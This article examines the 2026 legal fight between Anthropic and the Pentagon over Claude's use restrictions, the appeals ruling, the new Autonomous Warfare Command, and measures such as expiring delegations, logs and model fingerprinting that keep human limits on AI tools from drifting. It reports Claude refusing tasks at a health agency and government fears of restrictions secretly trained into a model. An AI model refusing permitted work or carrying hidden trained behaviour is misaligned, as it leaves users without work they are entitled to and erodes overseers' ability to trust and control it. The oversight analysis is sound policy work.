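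The argument worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The documents in Lin's case don't show what worried the executive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to the use.

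On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Lin later counted this contradiction against the government.

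Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, when Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* reproduces the email. The only change Michael still required in it was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in the contract. One plausible reading is that the first phrase allows only what a law authorizes, while the second allows anything that no law forbids.

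### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and challenges to them go to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

Lin ruled on the narrower law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company.

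The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product so that it doesn't work as the government needs. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if Anthropic did it with "noble intentions". The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a defense system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the decision lets the secretary make any contractor choose between agreeing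 to his demands and risking the designation.

Both rulings can stand because the second law doesn't require hostile intent. But the judges also viewed the technical risk differently. The majority relied partly on tasks that Claude had refused and on the possibility that Anthropic could push updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Lin's order describes refusals at a health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. The order also notes that an update means replacing the whole model, which the department tests before use.

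According to Anthropic's brief, as reported in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, the government replied that testing might miss restrictions that Anthropic had secretly trained into a model. Testing can miss things in any supplier's model, so this is a better argument for more testing than for excluding one company.

The department had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed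 three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### Should a supplier have a say?

The department argues that decisions about lawful force belong to an elected government. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that officials also argued the military must have full discretion over lawful uses of any tool it buys, without negotiating them with the vendor. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the department, adds that the department can't plan properly if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

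As a practical example, Michael told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. The patrol ship's captain has five minutes and can't spend part of that time trying to reach a company executive.

Amodei publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company said that Claude can't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic knows its own models' failures. On surveillance, it argued that AI can be used to monitor Americans in ways that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei also offered to help the department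 switch to another supplier if it wanted one.

The department is right about decisions that come up during an operation. Its argument is weaker against an exclusion that everyone knows in advance, because the navy can plan around it, much as it plans around the load limit set by a crane's maker. Tests could also settle Anthropic's claim about reliability, and the answer might change as models improve.

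The claim about surveillance is different because a perfectly reliable model would make mass surveillance easier. Congress is better placed than a supplier or the Pentagon to answer this question about citizens' rights, but one of those two will decide it by default until Congress does.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, Anthropic's restrictions would have had little practical effect on the department. But neither US law nor Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" includes weapons that the department says it doesn't want. Parnell's statement describes present intentions, which a new secretary could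 change.

Despite the insults, the two sides agree on some points. Lin called it undisputed that the department may choose its own suppliers, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. So the lawsuits are mostly about the penalty. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

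Neither restriction would have limited the patrol ship's planning tool. The tool doesn't watch Americans, and it isn't an autonomous weapon because a captain approves each use of force. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on the school in Minab, but that such a use wouldn't have violated Anthropic's restrictions. A navy that wants limits on target nomination or proposed responses has to write them itself.

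### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published an excerpt. The excerpt bars the Pentagon from letting the model independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This forbids less than it appears to, because Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgment and leaves open what that means.

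Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, concluded that the excerpt doesn't give OpenAI the right Anthropic wanted, an independent right to prohibit lawful uses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement. In an internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater", though he runs a competitor that had just lost the business.

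ExecutiveGov reported in February that Elon Musk's company xAI had also signed an agreement for the use of its Grok model on classified systems. Because Hegseth's January order applies to every contract for AI services, other suppliers' newer contracts should contain the "any lawful use" clause too. The legal limits on their models then come mostly from law and orders, the first two rows of the table, and the Pentagon writes many of those orders itself.

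### What Congress has done

Congress has so far mainly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defense act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models and develop a common way to test them. None of these acts requires a captain to approve anything, but the duty to notify Congress makes it harder to weaken the directive unnoticed.

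The 2026 proposals go further, but they don't bind anyone until Congress passes them. They include the House bill on human control and the Senate panel's rules. A separate Senate bill concerns incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If other suppliers can see as little as Anthropic could, they can report only the incidents that the military tells them about.

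### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the plan for setting it up. A memo of 30 November schedules three steps:

- by 4 December, orders to the services on career fields for robotics
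- by 31 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment
- by 7 January 2027, a nominee for its first permanent commander

The command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027. It needs a statute, but according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. Much of the command's work could therefore start without a vote.

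The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. The published wording doesn't mention human judgment or limits on autonomy, but the directive still applies to the command's weapons.

The command could still come to set limits in practice. According to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, each service will establish its own component. If one headquarters buys the drones and shapes the training, it may also choose the drones' default settings, which busy crews often leave unchanged. A shared default would affect hundreds of crews at once, protecting them if the AI acts only when the captain approves and exposing them if it acts unless the captain objects. Whoever writes the command's rules should have to publish the defaults within the military and name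 the officer who chose them.

### How to keep a limit from drifting

A limit can loosen without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a captain might ask for a looser setting during a bad week and nobody restores the old one, or the supplier might replace the model. Four precautions help prevent this.

A commander should set out what a captain may let the tool do in a written order, called a delegation. The order should expire unless someone renews it, so that the permission doesn't continue just because nobody has thought about it. Renewal can become a formality, so the officer who renews the order should first have to read the logs and the latest test results.

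According to Lin's order, a deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before operational use, so it is easy to tell when the model changed. But the test prompts imitate real applications in general and may not include a scenario such as a drone near a disputed strait.

In September 2026, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A ship whose tool ran on Claude would have received a different model with the same screen and buttons, and the crisis games described earlier show how differently two models can behave.

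Suppose each model gives the 720 test answers proposed earlier, and the old one ranks firing first in 36 of them and the new one in 72 (these figures are invented). A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. With only 60 answers each, the same rates would give three and six, a difference that could easily be chance.

The earlier tests for empty approval need logs of proposals and refusals, but these logs can also reveal a change in the tool. If it proposes jamming twice as often in May as in April while the traffic in the strait stays the same, someone should find out why. An officer ashore should read the logs, because the crew may get used to a gradual change. The navy should also own the logs and keep them in a supplier-independent format, or it could lose its basis for comparison when it changes suppliers.

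The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows that having the authority to withdraw a tool doesn't ensure that it can be withdrawn quickly. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a memo in early March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defense. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions. The memo called the products an "unacceptable" risk, yet sources told CBS News that the military was using Claude in the war on Iran at the time. The removal took until about October because the department had let its work depend on the tool.

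A ship's crew can avoid becoming dependent on the tool by practising without it, perhaps for one watch a week. If the crew can't manage that watch, the captain has the formal authority to switch off the tool but little practical ability to do so.

### A sample delegation for the patrol ship

All figures and dates are invented. The fleet commander signs the order and addresses it to the captain.

1. This delegation runs from 06:00 on 1 March to 06:00 on 15 March. It ends earlier if the ship leaves the strait or its rules of engagement change.
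2. The tool may turn cameras, label objects and tune the jammer without transmitting. It may send the standard radio warning unless you veto it within 20 seconds.
3. You must approve each use of the jammer. If four or more drones approach together, the jammer may start by itself under an order that you have signed that day. Your order must fix the area, the duration and the excluded frequencies, and lapses after two hours.
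4. The tool may aim the gun only if you approve, and it may not fire. Before you fire on its proposal, a second officer with a separate source of information must agree.
5. The tool may not nominate any person or place ashore as a target.
6. This delegation covers only the model, instructions, connections and timers that the fleet tested on 20 February. If any of them changes, switch the tool off until the test officer clears the new version in writing.
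7. Record every proposal, what the screen showed, and whether you approved, refused, asked for evidence or did not answer. Send the log ashore every week.
8. Any officer on the bridge may switch the tool off. Only you may switch it on again.
9. You may tighten any of these limits. Only I may loosen them, in writing. In an emergency the duty admiral may loosen them by recorded message for up to six hours.
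10. Nothing here limits your right and duty to defend the ship by other means.

The emergency exception in paragraph 9 is debatable because it is the easiest way for the limit to drift. Without it, though, a captain suddenly facing a real war would have to wait for a signature or break the order, and crews who learn to break one order may not respect the next. The six-hour limit and the recording mean someone has to justify each extension.

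Paragraph 6 has a more practical weakness, because the captain can't tell from the screen that someone has replaced the model. If the model runs on the ship's own computers, software can calculate a digital fingerprint of its files and refuse to start the model if the fingerprint has changed. If it runs in a supplier's data centre, the crew can't check the files, so the contract should require the supplier to announce each change before making it. Such a clause gives the supplier no say over the use of force, so Hegseth's objection to Anthropic's terms wouldn't apply.
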